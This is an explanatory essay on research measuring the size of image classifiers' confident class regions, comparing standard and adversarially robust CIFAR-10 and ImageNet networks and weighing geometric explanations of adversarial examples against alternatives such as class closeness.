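Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network confidently assigns to that class, which for CIFAR-10 means with a probability above 90%. The manifold for "cat" contains many cat photographs, along with every pattern of static that the network labels "cat" with that confidence.

Nobody can list such a set, so the researchers sampled it. Each sample starts as 3,072 pixel values drawn at random between 0 and 1. A search then repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the probability of "cat" fastest, and stops when the probability passes the threshold. This is a targeted attack with no perturbation budget.

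Their main measure of a region's size is the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the samples scatter in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, then

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Three directions with variances of 1, 1 and 1 give 9/3 = 3. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2, because one direction accounts for most of the variance.

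The number of distinguishable images in a region can grow exponentially with its dimension. If we can tell ten steps apart in each direction, a region with 10 dimensions holds 10¹⁰ distinguishable images and one with 3,060 dimensions holds 10³⁰⁶⁰. The paper's title refers to this difference between networks and people as "exponential misalignment."

### From 3,060 dimensions to 250

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the regions had a participation ratio of about 3,060, close to the maximum of 3,072. Photographs of a single class had a ratio of about 10. Across 18 networks, the regions' ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust networks. The table shows four of the networks.

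| Training | Robust accuracy | Participation ratio of the regions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | about 3,060 |
| Single-step adversarial training, 2020 | 43.2% | from 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) |
| Adversarial training with perturbed weights, 2020 | 60.0% | 289 (horse), 307 (dog) |
| Adversarial training with a redesigned architecture, 2023 | 71.1% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog), 140 (horse) |

The samples from the standard network look like static. In the last two networks, a few samples from the smallest regions look like the animals they are supposed to be.

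Larger images gave similar results. In an ImageNet ResNet-50 with standard training, the class regions had more than 130,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions, while photographs of one class had about 20. The ratio between the two again fell in more robust networks. CLIP's regions had about 135,000 dimensions, and the search could find noise images that CLIP matched with high confidence to a string of random letters.

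The second row of the table is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that robustness requires regions about as small as those of human concepts. The network in that row reached 43% robust accuracy, even though its frog region was, by this measure, nearly as large as the regions of a network with no robust accuracy.

### How far it is to a region

To explain why large regions should matter, Salvatore and colleagues model a region as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions inside a cube with D dimensions. A random starting point and a random centre differ by an average squared distance of 1/6 in each direction. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no width, the starting point has to cover all of that distance. In the other d directions, it only has to reach the ellipsoid's surface. If R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes, then

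squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)²

and the second term is zero if R is larger than √(d/6).

With D = 3,072, the first term is 510 for a region with 10 dimensions, 470 for one with 250 and only 2 for one with 3,060. But the second term can be large if the region is narrow, so even a region with nearly every dimension can be far away. With 3,060 dimensions, the total is about 9 when R = 20 and about 311 when R = 5.

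As expected, the average squared distance from noise to a region was smaller for larger regions, ranging from about 600 for the smallest to close to zero for the largest. The formula cannot exceed D/6, or 512, so it doesn't fit the smallest regions exactly. One reason may be that the search gives only an upper bound on the shortest distance. Searches that started from photographs gave slightly shorter distances, which correlated strongly with those from noise.

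These distances are not input margins, because the search has to reach 90% confidence in one particular class, while an attacker only has to cross the nearest boundary into any other class. A perturbation within the usual 8/255 budget has a squared length of at most 3, yet the most robust network in the table has a 29% error rate under attacks of that size.

### Dimensions inherited from the noise

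The choice of starting point may account for much of the result. Uniform noise has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083, in each of the 3,072 directions, so its participation ratio is 3,072. In a standard network, the search barely moves before it reaches the threshold, so the samples are still almost pure noise. The variances that Salvatore and colleagues measured for standard networks do cluster around 0.1.

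The blogger mindthemanifold repeated the sampling starting from images of a single uniform colour and got a participation ratio of about 3. Three numbers specify a uniform colour, so here too the result matches the dimension of the starting points. The blogger thinks neither figure is correct and concludes that the method depends too heavily on the starting points.

This also weakens the link between dimension and distance. The farther the search has to move, the less the samples resemble the original noise, so a longer distance tends to come with a lower participation ratio, whatever the region's shape.

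A region can also have a low participation ratio without being thin. Suppose we brighten or darken each noise image as a whole by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.07 on the scale from 0 to 1. If we ignore the pixels that this pushes past the ends of the scale, the ratio falls from 3,072 to about 290. The images still scatter at least as widely as before in every direction, but one direction now has a much larger variance than the rest. In the robust networks, the range of variances did widen at both ends, so some real narrowing seems to have occurred.

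The comparison with people has a similar problem, because it sets a figure of 10 for a collection of photographs against a figure of 3,060 for everything a search could make the network accept. As mindthemanifold points out, a person still sees a cat after someone adds a little noise to the photograph, so the human region for "cat" also extends in every direction. Surrounding the subject of an image with strong noise raised the participation ratio to roughly 250.

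Noise may also favour some classes over others. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020), adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images made a network assign many of them to one class, apparently "frog". The frog class also had the largest region in the network with 43% robust accuracy. A search that starts from noise may partly measure how much noise resembles each class.

### Confidence and stretch

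The 90% threshold is harder for some networks to reach than for others. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) found that robust CIFAR-10 networks are generally less confident than standard ones. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) found that most of the robust networks they tested had an average confidence of about 67%. Many photographs that such a network classifies correctly therefore fall outside its 90% region. Part of the shrinkage could come from the fixed threshold, and a threshold set relative to each network's usual confidence would be a fairer test.

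Stretch could also explain why the two quantities change together. Suppose the logit of "cat" has to rise by 8 relative to its strongest rival to reach the threshold. If the stretch from pixels to logits is 300, a move of 0.02 might be enough. If the stretch is 10, the search has to move at least 0.57. Adversarial training that lowers the stretch would therefore make the network more robust and put its confident regions farther from the noise. The evidence from the 18 networks is a correlation, and none of the experiments changed the size of a region while keeping the stretch fixed.

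The account is also partly circular. Saying that every image lies close to every class's region is almost the same as saying that targeted attacks succeed with small perturbations. Region size explains why they succeed only if we can measure it independently of how large a perturbation an attack needs.

### An earlier measurement with the opposite trend

Stanislav Fort had measured the same kind of region before, using a different method. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022), Fort, Cubuk and colleagues took random flat slices through pixel space and searched each one for an image that the network would assign to a chosen class. In a three-dimensional room, a random line almost always misses a given line, but a random plane almost always hits it. Similarly, the fewer dimensions a slice needs to reliably contain a "cat", the more dimensions the cat region has.

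For a standard CIFAR-10 network, every class region had more than 3,000 dimensions by this method, which agrees with the 2026 figure. But here the better networks had larger regions. The dimension rose with more training data and wider layers, and networks with larger regions were more robust to random noise and 15 other kinds of image corruption. Averaging several networks, however, improved accuracy but shrank the regions.

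The two trends don't directly contradict each other, because Fort and colleagues didn't test adversarially trained networks, and resisting random corruption is much easier than resisting an attack. But together the trends show that smaller regions don't always make a classifier better or more robust.

The two papers also give different figures for photographs. Fort and colleagues put the participation ratio of a single CIFAR-10 class at about 260, while the later paper puts it at about 10. If 260 were right, the most robust networks would already match natural images. But the usual formula can't give 260, because Fort and colleagues report in the same appendix that about 98 directions contain 90% of a class's variance. Even if that variance were spread evenly over the 98 directions, the ratio could not exceed 98/0.81, or about 121.

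### Older arguments from high dimension

The idea that high-dimensional geometry causes adversarial examples is older than this account. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied two classes that lie on concentric spheres. They proved that, for any model, the error rate limits how far the average point can be from the nearest error. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) emphasized the many directions that lead away from a thin sheet of images. Boundary tilting also makes classifiers vulnerable in these directions.

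*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), by Shafahi and colleagues, makes a more general argument about a cube of possible images. When a cube has thousands of dimensions, almost every point in a region that fills less than half of it lies close to the region's edge. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate the theorem as follows. An image of a given class is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, with probability at least

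1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. If its images are spread evenly over the whole cube, U is 1, and the probability is above 99% for ε = 1, however many pixels there are.

Real photographs are far from evenly spread. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of a box around each class in three image collections. For images with n pixel values, the volume was e^(−λn), with λ between 0.66 and 2.97. Such small volumes make the density U so large that the formula gives a negative probability for perturbations of realistic size, so we can't conclude anything about these images from the theorem.

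Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, showed that whether a robust classifier exists depends on whether the data concentrate in small volumes like these. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) had earlier replied that people seem to be robust classifiers with low error rates. *From Approximation to Emergence* also treats the sphere results as a warning about geometry that probably cannot by itself explain practical adversarial examples.

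Image size still affected robustness in experiments. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained networks on the same pictures at several resolutions. For the most robust network on food photographs, the average squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool it on 90% of images fell almost sixfold as the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side. The total L2 length of the perturbation rose from about 2.0 to 5.2, but distances between the pictures grew about sixfold, so the perturbation became smaller relative to those distances. The researchers do not settle whether geometry or the design of the networks is responsible.

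Salvatore and colleagues agree that high dimension is to blame, but they locate it in each class's region rather than in the number of pixels, which is fixed, or in photographs, which vary in few directions. The size of a class's region depends on training, so on their account better training could shrink it.

### Into a class and out of it

The size of a region affects attacks into a class differently from attacks out of it. If the "dog" region is small, it should be harder to get other images classified as dogs. But this doesn't protect photographs of dogs, which an attacker only has to push out of the region.

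Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove a result about attacks into a class that shows how strongly size matters. For evenly spread points, aiming at a region that fills a share V of the cube adds at most about

√(ln(1/V) / π)

to the L2 distance in the bound. This is 0.86 for a tenth of the cube and 2.1 for a millionth. Modest differences in volume therefore have little effect, while a share of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ allows for an extra distance of 27. This supports the idea that only an exponentially small region can be far from most points, although the theorem does not cover real photographs.

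Attacks that move an image out of its class depend on the regions of the other classes. In a ten-class network, dogs and horses share eight of their nine rival regions, so region size alone gives little reason to expect one class to be much more exposed than the other. Yet exposure differed widely between classes when Schwinn and colleagues attacked 17 robust CIFAR-10 networks. Attacks succeeded most often on birds, cats, deer and dogs, while horses and the four kinds of vehicle resisted them well.

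The regions for deer, dogs and horses were all much smaller than average in the network with 71% robust accuracy. The search for samples also failed completely for dogs in one robust network and for horses in another. Whether a small region exposed a class's own images or protected them, these three classes should be similarly robust, but horses do better than deer and dogs. Distances between classes fit the results better, since Lee and colleagues found that classes with closer neighbours tended to be less robust.

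Closeness also explains the wrong labels better than region size does. Schwinn and colleagues found that confusions mostly ran in both directions within pairs, such as cats and dogs, cars and trucks, or planes and ships. We would expect this if closeness matters, because the distance between two classes is the same in both directions. A difference in region size should instead produce confusions that run from the smaller region to the larger. Some pairs, such as planes and ships, also have similar backgrounds, so closeness here need not mean that the objects themselves look alike.

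Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, counted how often attacks moved images out of each class and into it in an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The classes that received the most attacked images also tended to have the lowest robust accuracy. A large region would explain why a class receives many attacked images, but such a class should also keep more of its own. Close neighbours fit this result better, because a class can both lose images to them and receive images from them. The result covers only ten classes in one network design.

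Region size also can't explain which images of a class fail, because the regions are the same for all of them. In the tests by Schwinn and colleagues, all 17 networks misclassified 2,471 of the 10,000 test images, while no network misclassified another 3,319. Such differences depend on where each image lies relative to the boundaries.
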